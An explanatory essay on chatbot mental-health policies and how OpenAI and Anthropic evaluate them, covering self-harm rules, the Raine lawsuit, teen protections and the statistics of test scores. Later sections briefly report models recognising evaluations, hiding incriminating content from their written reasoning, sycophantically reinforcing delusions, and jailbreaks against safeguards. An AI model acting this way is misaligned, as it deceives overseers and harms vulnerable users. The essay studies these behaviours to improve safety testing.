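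For delusions, the model should affirm the user's feelings without affirming the belief. If a user calmly says that newscasters can read their thoughts, the model may gently ask about times when this did not happen. If the user is frightened, OpenAI wants the model to suggest a clinician or someone they trust, and treats asking the gentle question alone as a minor fault. In the example for mania, a user who has not slept for two nights asks for flights to Iceland the next day. The model should encourage rest and not look up flights. This is debatable because the model has only a few sentences to go on when it sets aside a lawful request from someone who may be an adult.

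For emotional reliance, the model should be warm but not present itself as a replacement for people. OpenAI rejects replies that return a user's romantic feelings or agree that friends will never understand. Its sample reply to someone who prefers chatbots to people encourages human contact, but also offers to be there at any time. The sample reply to a delusional user also ends with an invitation to keep talking. Each reply makes sense on its own, but both could be wrong for someone who is delusional and already spends most of the day with the chatbot. A policy writer has to decide which guide takes priority for that person.

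### The Model Spec's self-harm rules, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI gives each instruction in the Model Spec a level of authority. Users and developers cannot override the top level, which OpenAI has called "rules", "platform" and "root" in different versions. They can change lower-level defaults, so a company that builds a homework app on OpenAI's model could tell the model to respond to a distressed pupil with only a referral.

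| Version | Encouraging or enabling self-harm | Changing the subject or ending the conversation | Related guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Banned at the top level | The model "should not" do it, by default | Help users feel heard; offer crisis resources |
| February 2025 | Banned at the top level | The model should "never" do it, by default | Avoid diagnoses and unrealistic reassurance |
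| October 2025 | Banned at the top level | The model should "never" do it, by default | Watch for indirect signs, delusions and mania; protect real-world ties |

The October 2025 additions on delusion, mania and relationships are also at the top level, and they give the model a reason to limit its own role. Under the February rules on self-harm and mental health, the model was supposed to stay in the conversation and encourage outside support, but those rules didn't cover a user who came back to the subject day after day.

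In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants. This could help with a crisis that shows only across several chats, if the model treats the history as evidence of risk as well as preference.

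The self-harm rules probably carry over in substance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar", with an essentially unchanged chain of command. He noticed less emphasis on preventing physical harm in OpenAI's explanation of the top level's purpose. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. That is a serious weakness in this area, where difficult cases are common.

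All of these versions describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and the models may not behave that way. OpenAI admitted in February 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes the company making the same admission in October 2026.

### Did OpenAI weaken its rules before Adam Raine's death?

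Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and amended their complaint in October. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint from the family's side, describes the new allegation that OpenAI twice removed suicide safeguards to increase engagement. The archived rules support parts of this account and contradict others.

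The first alleged removal of a safeguard came in May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, quotes guidelines from July 2022 that instructed the chatbot to "Provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that.'" The 2024 text told the model not to change or quit the conversation, so the written approach moved from refusal towards engagement. The quoted sentence does not show whether the older instruction covered every mention of suicide or only requests for harmful content, so it is unclear how large the change was.

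The family's side also alleges that staying engaged became the "primary directive" and the ban on encouraging self-harm a secondary one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) ranked them the other way round, making the ban a rule that nobody could override and staying in the conversation a default. OpenAI wrote that it had not yet used the document in that form, although it had based parts of it on earlier training guidelines, so the text is weak evidence of how the company had trained GPT-4o.

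The second alleged removal came in February 2025. According to the family's side, OpenAI reduced the ban to taking care in risky situations and trying to prevent "imminent" harm, which left ChatGPT free to discuss methods as long as death was not imminent. This does not match the archived text. The imminent-harm rule is separate, and OpenAI kept the ban under its own top-level heading. In the example under that heading, the model refuses a request for methods though the user doesn't indicate when they might act. The complaint is right that self-harm was missing from the new list of disallowed content. Mowshowitz's outline of that version, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists self-harm as a separate item further down.

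Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, told Ostrovsky that the instructions to keep the conversation going and not to encourage self-harm contradict each other. They are compatible in principle, since crisis counsellors follow both every day. But the objection is stronger in practice, because a model that follows both imperfectly has more chances to encourage self-harm the longer it talks.

The documents do not show OpenAI's motive. *News Alert* reports that Adam's use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 in April, while the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. A worsening crisis could also produce this pattern without any change in the rules, and OpenAI may change a model well before or after it publishes a new Spec.

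OpenAI did not respond to Ostrovsky's request for comment on the amended complaint. Dataconomy's *New ChatGPT rules target self harm and sexual role play* (2025) reports that the company has denied the allegations. In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had bypassed its safety measures.

If ChatGPT did encourage him, as his parents allege, it broke a rule OpenAI had already written. The case would then be mainly about training and testing. The criticism of the rules that seems strongest is narrower than the complaint's: OpenAI told the model never to leave the conversation when it had not yet written a top-level rule about protecting the user's ties to other people.

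### How Anthropic's guidance differs

Anthropic also wants its chatbot to stay and support the user. In December 2025 the company wrote that Claude should respond to suicidal thoughts with compassion and point people to helplines, professionals, friends or family where possible. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 requires the model to give emergency information when someone's life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise. Claude may stop suggesting professional help if a user asks, but only if there are no signs of risk.

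On dependence, Anthropic lets Claude provide emotional support while helping the person find other sources of it. OpenAI's position is close to this, and the two companies differ more in how they write the rules. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. An appeal to good character may work better in situations nobody foresaw, but testers can more easily grade a response as pass or fail against a specific rule.

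Anthropic has also given some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, but tells them not to use it when a user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. OpenAI's instruction never to quit is broader, since it applies to mental-health conversations in general.

### Separate rules for teenagers

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), it promised to put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships, avoid both condescending to teenagers and treating them as adults, and be clear about what they can expect. The model should take extra care with self-harm, romantic roleplay, disordered eating, dangerous activities and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. If danger is imminent, it should urge the teenager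 to contact emergency services or a crisis line. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

In August 2026, OpenAI set stricter rules for ChatGPT for Teens than its October 2025 rules for users in general. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), the teen chatbot must avoid romantic wording, must not make users emotionally dependent on it and must not suggest that it is conscious or can feel. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, added that it should not call itself a friend. The October 2025 rules allow a warm reply to someone who confesses romantic feelings for the chatbot, including reassurance that the feelings are fine if they do not affect the person's relationships with other people.

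The case for a stricter rule is that teenagers are still learning how relationships work, and a program that claims to care about them gives them a false picture of one. The rule is also easier to test, because testers can search for forbidden phrases. But a chatbot can encourage dependence without using the word "friend", by being patient and available at any hour. A lonely teenager might also take a sudden change of tone as rejection. OpenAI's promise not to be condescending only partly addresses this risk.

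*OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would give teenagers narrower answers about weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless. This puts safety first, so some teenagers with ordinary questions will get less help.

The content rules seem to have worked better than the parental alerts, which failed in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, found that the teen version did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* (2026).

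### When the written policy was the fault

Meta's own rules permitted harmful conversations with children. In August 2025 Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots when building and training them. The standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to describe a child as attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

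Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, according to Reuters. The document included a caveat that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal ones. That may explain how such passages were approved, because reviewers who ask only whether a reply is tolerable can accept replies that nobody would have proposed as a goal.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which is hard to reconcile with approval by so many departments. Later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers, and to direct teenagers to expert resources instead of discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with them. OpenAI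 marks a similar response to suicide, a referral without further conversation, as a violation. Meta also limited which of its AI characters teenagers could use, and in January 2026 it announced that it would suspend their access to the characters while it built a new version.

Better testing against the same standards would not have exposed the original fault, because a grader who applied them correctly would have passed a romantic reply to a child. The public learned of the problem only because Reuters obtained the document, which is a good argument for publishing the rules that apply to minors.

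## Building and scoring the tests before launch

A behaviour policy helps with a release decision only if the company can measure how often a model follows it. Developers do this by running an evaluation, in which they give the model a fixed set of conversations and mark each reply as acceptable or unacceptable. OpenAI's October 2025 work on suicide, delusion and emotional reliance is a good example because the company published its procedure, its before-and-after scores, and some results from clinicians.

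### From a definition of harm to a score

OpenAI lists five steps: defining the problem, starting to measure it, asking outside experts to review the definitions, changing the model or the product, and measuring again. In one of its published examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are targeting them and putting thoughts into their head, and asks how to make it stop. Such a conversation could become a test case as follows.

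The company first decides which conversations to test. OpenAI's mental health taxonomy covers psychosis, mania and less severe signs such as isolated delusions, so it includes the aircraft case. OpenAI chose not to start with depression because its work on suicide already covered the most acute form, and the clinicians it consulted agreed. However, both tests could miss someone who is deeply depressed but not suicidal.

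Next, the testers collect cases. OpenAI picks conversations that are likely to draw a bad reply rather than sampling at random. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the chosen conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad replies from past models. In the aircraft case, the chatbot might already have agreed several times that the planes are a threat. The new model writes the next reply, and the test scores only that reply. This shows whether the model can change course after a conversation has gone wrong, but not whether it would have let the conversation go wrong in the first place. Testing that requires a multi-turn test, which scores a whole conversation.

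Clinicians then help decide what a good reply looks like. OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. They wrote ideal replies, and analysed and rated the replies of different models. The reply that OpenAI published for the aircraft case acknowledges the user's fear, states plainly that no aircraft can insert thoughts, offers a calming exercise and suggests people or a crisis line to contact. Many differently worded replies would be just as good, so the testers need criteria that apply to all of them, such as whether the reply affirms the delusion.

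The settings used to run the model can affect its test scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that August's ChatGPT update, says the company runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because most use happens at those settings. The company also switches off safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers. The scores therefore describe the model alone, and users of the full product may get better results.

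Clinicians would take far too long to mark a thousand long conversations rerun for each candidate version, so OpenAI uses an automated grader, a language model that scores another model's replies against a written policy. OpenAI's main measure, not_unsafe, is the share of test replies that do not break its content policy. A score of 0.926 means that 7.4% of the replies broke it. But a reply to a suicidal user that contained only a helpline number would probably pass, although OpenAI's Model Spec treats such a reply as a failure.

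Finally, the grader itself has to be checked. Clinicians can mark a sample of the same replies without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the company can compare the two. Overall agreement is a poor measure. If 5% of the replies are bad, a grader that passes everything will agree with the clinicians 95% of the time and catch none of the bad ones. A useful check measures both the share of bad replies that the grader catches and the share of good replies that it wrongly fails. OpenAI reported that clinicians and automated tests both found improvement, but neither its blog post nor its addendum to the GPT-5 system card includes these two figures, which is probably the most important omission from an otherwise fairly detailed account.

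### What the October 2025 update changed

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, the 15 August version of GPT-5. The addendum gives not_unsafe scores for both versions. The failure rates and reductions below are calculated from those scores.

| Test | August score | October score | August failures | October failures | Reduction in failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
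| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% |
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% |

The self-harm scores rose by less than 0.1, but failures fell by almost half. The October model still gave a disallowed reply in about one in nine hard cases on self-harm instructions.

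OpenAI created its tests for emotional reliance and mental health after the August model launched, then ran them on that model retrospectively. *Helping people when they need it most*, written after the GPT-5 launch, listed both subjects among the areas where OpenAI was still working on safety improvements. So OpenAI had no score from the mental health test when it decided to release the August model. The model later scored 0.273, failing nearly three quarters of a set of hard conversations about delusion and mania. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have delayed the launch had it seen that score, but the result would have been difficult to ignore.

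OpenAI chose the cases because they were difficult and warns that the error rates do not represent average use, so that score does not mean that most delusional users received a bad reply in August.

The company's blog post and its addendum also describe the results differently. For mental health and emotional reliance, the blog post gives what appear to be the same scores, rounded down, but calls them compliance with "desired behaviors". The addendum says only that the replies contained nothing disallowed. A reply can easily avoid disallowed content without showing the desired behaviors. For suicide and self-harm, the blog post reports a rise from 77% to 91%, which matches neither row in the table. OpenAI may have used different cases or a stricter grader. There are therefore three figures for how the October model handled self-harm: 89%, 91% and 93%.

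### What the clinicians found

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, comparing the October model with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that they found 39% fewer undesired replies from the October model on psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms (677 replies reviewed), 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm (630) and 42% fewer on emotional reliance (507).

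These large improvements are hard to reconcile with the automated scores. If the October model had failed 7.4% of the clinicians' mental health cases, as it did in the automated test, GPT-4o would have failed about 12%, since the October model had 39% fewer failures. The August version of GPT-5 failed 72.7% of the automated cases, which would make it six times worse than GPT-4o. It seems more likely that the clinicians saw different cases or applied a stricter standard, and that they disliked many more than 7.4% of the October model's replies. OpenAI published only the relative reductions, so outsiders can't check this.

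The clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of replies, and some of that agreement must have been luck. If two clinicians each approved a random 80% of replies, they would agree 68% of the time, so 74% agreement, the midpoint of the reported range, would be only slightly better than chance. If they each approved a random half, they would agree 50% of the time, and 74% would be respectable. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but doesn't say what share of replies the clinicians approved.

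A simple model shows how such disagreement affects a claimed score. Assume that every reply has a correct verdict and that each clinician independently reaches it with probability *a*. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Agreement of 71% to 77% therefore requires *a* to be between about 82% and 87%. If 92% of a chatbot's replies are good, a clinician who is right 85% of the time will approve about 79% of all its replies, 78% correctly and 1% by mistake. A clinician who is always right would give the same chatbot a score of 92%.

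An automated grader removes this inconsistency by applying the same interpretation of the policy every time. But when clinicians disagree about a reply, its grade matches only some of their judgments. A score of 92% therefore means that the model met OpenAI's interpretation of good care in 92% of cases, and a psychiatrist may well approve fewer of the same replies.

When models are compared, though, random disagreement tends to hide improvement. If the true rate of bad replies fell from 40% to 20%, clinicians who were right 85% of the time would report a fall from 43% to 29%, so a reduction of half would look like a reduction of about a third. The clinicians' results may therefore understate how much the model improved, which could explain part of the gap between their 39% and the grader's 90%. The evidence that the October model was better than GPT-4o seems strong, but the evidence for how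 good it was in absolute terms is much weaker.

### How many cases a test needs

OpenAI's test on suicide and self-harm had more than 1,000 cases, and the October model scored 91%. With exactly 1,000 cases, the standard error is √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 1.8 points either way, so the model's true score on cases of this kind is probably between 89.2% and 92.8%. The rise from 77% is far too large to be luck, but a later version that scored 90% might be no worse than this one.

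The margin covers only the luck of the draw. It would stay at 1.8 points if the grader systematically missed a certain kind of bad reply, or if all the cases were in English and most of the users were not. (OpenAI does not break its October 2025 scores down by language or country.)

Showing that a failure is rare takes many trials. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. With no failures in 1,000 trials, it can show only that the rate is below about 0.3%.

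The difference matters for a product as large as ChatGPT. If each of the estimated 1.8 million users a week who show explicit signs of suicidal intent received one critical reply, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 5,400 bad replies a week, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 180.

An automated grader makes 30,000 trials practical, but it also makes mistakes. If it wrongly fails 1% of good replies, people will have to read about 300 flagged replies even when the model has done nothing wrong. If it misses a fifth of bad replies, the company will need about 37,500 clean trials instead of 30,000.

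Choosing the test conversations is harder still. Cases picked for their difficulty can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, and a random sample of 30,000 messages would include only about three with possible signs of psychosis or mania. To make a claim about vulnerable users, a company needs thousands of fairly typical conversations with them, and it has to find those conversations with a classifier that makes errors.

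OpenAI now tries to estimate rare failures with a method it calls deployment simulation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the final reply, and grades the result automatically. Before the July 2026 launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, the method predicted that disallowed mental health replies would fall from 0.03% of conversation turns to 0.02%. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, whose real failure rates it could measure, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2, and the errors were larger for rarer categories.

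This is a clever way to use real conversations without exposing anyone to an untested model, but the mental health result is less reliable than it looks. OpenAI compared many categories at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons, so on average one in ten categories with no real change would appear to have changed. The sample also includes only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and they may differ from those who refuse.

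The level is puzzling too. At 0.02% of turns, disallowed mental health replies would be about twice as common as the messages that OpenAI estimated in 2025 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but a model can't mishandle more of these conversations than it takes part in. The category may be broader, since OpenAI's mental health test also covers isolated delusions, or such conversations may have become more common. Many of the flagged replies may also have been false alarms.

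### Scores in 2026

As promised, OpenAI added the two new tests to its baseline safety tests, and they first appeared in the card for GPT-5.1 in November 2025. GPT-5.1 Instant, the version for everyday chat, did somewhat worse on both than the October model, though better than the August one. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting adult results for mental health and emotional reliance from multi-turn tests with simulated users. For single replies, the self-harm test comes closest to a continuous record.

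| Model | Self-harm score | Failures | System card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.926 | 7.4% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.961 | 3.9% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.987 | 1.3% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.917 | 8.3% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.945 | 5.5% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.846 | 15.4% | August 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.844 | 15.6% | August 2026 |
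| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.875 | 12.5% | August 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.937 | 6.3% | August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.934 | 6.6% | August 2026 |

OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards because it changes its policies, graders and cases over time. The table can't be extended back to October 2025 because the categories have also changed. That month's addendum has separate scores for self-harm intent and self-harm instructions, while the July and August 2026 cards have a single "standard" score.

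Comparisons within a single card are more reliable, and they don't show steady progress. The failure rate of the Thinking models fell to 1.3% with GPT-5.4, then rose to 8.3% with GPT-5.5. A company that assumed each new model was at least as safe as the last would have missed that increase. Two updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, the everyday model, cut its failures by more than half in May and June without changing its name, so anyone checking how ChatGPT handles self-harm needs to know the date as well as the model.

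The August card was the first to include separate tests for users under 18. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm and 0.921 on emotional reliance, but only 0.808 on eating disorders. OpenAI wrote that it saw no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models, although the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 0.635 on eating disorders. That 17-point gap could be due to chance only if the test had fewer than about 50 independent cases, so either the test is very small or OpenAI's statement is mistaken. Publishing the number of cases beside each score would show which is true.

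In September, OpenAI released a more capable generation of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) renames the main measure "safe completion rate" and applies it to a model's actions as well as its words. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all the safety tests and improved in all six under-18 categories, most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as their predecessors on the standard safety tests. Luna did slightly worse on the under-18 self-harm test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

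The card also describes an added set of self-harm conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer the danger from the whole exchange. Astra made significant gains on these. OpenAI also added a measure of needless refusals, which it plots against safety to expose models that score well by refusing too much. Astra did better than earlier models on both measures.

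OpenAI added MentalHealthBench, its open benchmark, to the published tests in October. The benchmark appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark, it criticised most earlier evaluations for concentrating on emergencies and using broad, predefined criteria. OpenAI's own tests of October 2025 also seem to concentrate on emergencies.

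### How a good score can mislead

OpenAI built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it exaggerates progress. An old and a new model could be equally good, each failing on 10% of conversations independently of the other. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score zero and the new one about 90%. This effect may explain some of the jump from 0.273 to 0.926, but probably not all of it, since OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies fell by 65% to 80% in real use.

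A test built from past failures will also tend to miss kinds of failure nobody has noticed yet. Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in August 2026 that newer models had become much better with users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as roleplay about suicide.

The grader can have the same weaknesses as the model it marks. If both have learned to treat warm, validating language as kindness, the grader may pass a flattering reply that a psychiatrist would fail. More test cases won't fix this, because the grader will make the same mistake every time. Clinicians need to read a random sample of the replies the grader passed, not just the ones it flagged. By the rule of three, if they read 300 passed replies and find nothing wrong, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the passed replies are bad. This would take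 a small team perhaps a few days and would make the published scores much more convincing. A grader from another developer might also help, although models trained on similar text may make some of the same mistakes.

OpenAI can reasonably use the same taxonomies in training and scoring, since a company should train its model to follow the standard it believes in. But if the model learns the test conversations, or very similar ones, it may do well on the test and badly with a user who phrases things differently. OpenAI doesn't say in its October 2025 publications whether it kept the test conversations out of training.

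Choosing between versions of a chatbot by their test scores can inflate the winner's score. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions on 1,000 cases each and releases the one that scores highest. If their true score is 91%, the winner will on average score about 1.7 points too high by luck. Testing the chosen version again on new cases would correct for this.

OpenAI took more precautions with GPT-6 Astra, at least in other areas. It tested the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, and half of these came from an attacking model that had not been used to generate the training data. After training had finished, OpenAI also built several tests of whether the model follows restrictions. A company could do the same for mental health by asking clinicians who had not worked on the training data to write new conversations once the model was complete.

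A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a real user. OpenAI looks for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before answering, such as thoughts about how someone will grade or monitor it. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to the system card as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI also found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model hasn't recognised one.

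It is hard to say how much a model's ability to recognise a test affects its mental health scores. Real conversations contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones, which supports OpenAI's practice of drawing its cases from actual use. But a model may still detect a test if a long conversation is full of another model's bad replies, which it would never have written itself. A company could check for this by comparing a model's test replies with its replies to similar users after launch. If the model did much better on the test, the company would have reason to suspect that it could tell tests from real use.

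## Testing long conversations and the safeguards around the model

Scores for single replies are a poor guide to how a chatbot will respond to someone who talks to it every day for weeks. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The company wrote that ChatGPT might point to a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that went against its safeguards.

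### Why long conversations are harder

Long conversations are difficult partly because the chance of at least one bad reply grows with each risky message. If a model answers 99.3% of risky messages well and makes its mistakes at random, a user who sends 100 such messages has about an even chance of getting at least one bad reply, since 0.993¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.50.

The mistakes are unlikely to be random, though, because a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far. If it has agreed twenty times that the user's family is hostile, agreeing again fits the text better than sudden doubt. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* explains that a model treats the earlier dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent with it. A long chat also puts a lot of text between the latest message and any company instructions at the start, which may weaken the influence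 of those instructions.

Opening a new chat doesn't necessarily help, because ChatGPT's memory can carry a grievance or a romance with the chatbot into the next conversation, where the model may treat it as an established fact about the user.

Some risks become visible only over many messages. A question about finding a new home for a dog is ordinary from most users, but worrying from someone who has written about hopelessness all week. The two users need different replies, but a test that contains only the question can't distinguish between them.

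### Scripts, simulated users and real conversations

A multi-turn test needs something to stand in for the user, and the simplest choice is a script. Clinicians write the user's messages in advance, testers feed them to the model one at a time, and a grader scores the whole exchange. Every model gets the same messages, which makes the results easy to compare. But the messages can't adapt to the model's replies. If the model's third reply asks whether the user is safe, the scripted fourth message won't respond to the question, and the exchange becomes less like a real conversation the longer it runs.

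Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests with simulated users. Policy experts described each user's persona, aims and tactics, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote that user's messages, responding to each reply from the tested model. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. In its self-harm tests, Anthropic checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, and whether it shares too much or refuses too readily.

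The simulated user is the weak point of this method. A language model playing a suicidal person may be more articulate and easier to reassure than a real one. It also tends to reach the crisis within a few dozen messages, whereas a real user might first spend three months asking for help with homework.

Testers can avoid inventing a user by continuing real conversations. Anthropic takes past chats about mental health, suicide or self-harm that users shared through its feedback button and asks a new model to continue them from partway through, a technique called prefilling. Older Claude models wrote the earlier replies and sometimes handled the conversation badly, so the test measures whether the new model can recover from those mistakes. The conversations come only from users who chose to give feedback, and testers can't learn how those users would have responded to the new model's replies.

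Anthropic published scores for how several of its 2025 models handled self-harm in single messages, simulated conversations and real conversations that the models continued. It ran all of these tests without a system prompt, the written instructions given to a model before a conversation begins.

| Model | Single message with clear risk | Simulated conversation | Continued real conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
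| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models are within 1.5 points of each other on single messages, so a company that ran only that test would have had little reason to prefer one. On continued conversations, Opus 4.1 failed nearly two thirds of the time, compared with 9% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.1 did much worse on the real conversations than on the simulated ones, while Opus 4.5 did slightly better, so neither test can replace the other.

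In the same post, Anthropic reports that the three newer models it tested in simulated conversations scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. But when Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, the model corrected course only 10% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more, did so 37% of the time, though testers sometimes found its pushback excessive. These low figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic hadn't selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. Still, 10% is low enough that I wouldn't rely on a good simulated score alone to judge whether a chatbot is safe for a user whose delusion it has already encouraged.

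The September 2026 card covers newer models and adds a comparison between the API, which other businesses use to build on the model, and claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, where the model runs with a system prompt.

| Model | Single message, API | Simulated conversation, API | Simulated conversation, claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (± 14) | Not available there |
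| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

Anthropic keeps updating its tests, so the fall from Opus 4.5's 86% does not show that Claude has become worse. The gap within each row between single replies and whole conversations is more informative. If Fable 5.1 made random mistakes on 0.7% of risky messages, a conversation would need about 73 risky messages to bring the pass rate down to 60%, and the test conversations are probably much shorter than that. Either the model's replies get worse as a conversation develops, or the grading criteria are more demanding for a conversation than for a single reply, and both are likely.

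The margins also show that the test is small. If they are 95% margins, as in Anthropic's earlier post, a score of 60% give or take 14 points implies about 50 independent conversations. Fable 5 had a perfect score on claude.ai, but by the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be up to about 6% with that many conversations.

The system prompt raised Fable 5.1's score by 34 points, far more than chance would explain. Before launch, Anthropic had noticed that the model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, so it added instructions against this to the prompt. It also changed the prompt in June 2026, when it found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had regressed in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Rewriting a prompt is much quicker than retraining a model, but it protects only claude.ai users. A business that builds a companion app on the API has to write its own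 instructions. A company relying on a prompt should also test it in very long chats, where the prompt's influence may fade.

Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card for the models that followed in November.

### What OpenAI's 95% measures

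OpenAI has given a much higher figure, saying that the October 2025 model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, "reliable" means that the model reacted as the Model Spec prescribes. The figure therefore measures whether the model followed OpenAI's rules, and a reply can follow them without helping the user.

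The 95% figure means very different things depending on whether OpenAI counted conversations or replies. If 95% of conversations had no bad replies, one long conversation in 20 had at least one. If 95% of replies were good and the mistakes were random, a user who received 20 replies on sensitive topics would have only a 36% chance of all 20 being good.

The figure is also higher than the same model's scores on OpenAI's main tests, which were 91% for suicide and self-harm and 92% for mental health. Harder conversations should normally produce a lower score, so OpenAI probably used different cases or a more lenient standard.

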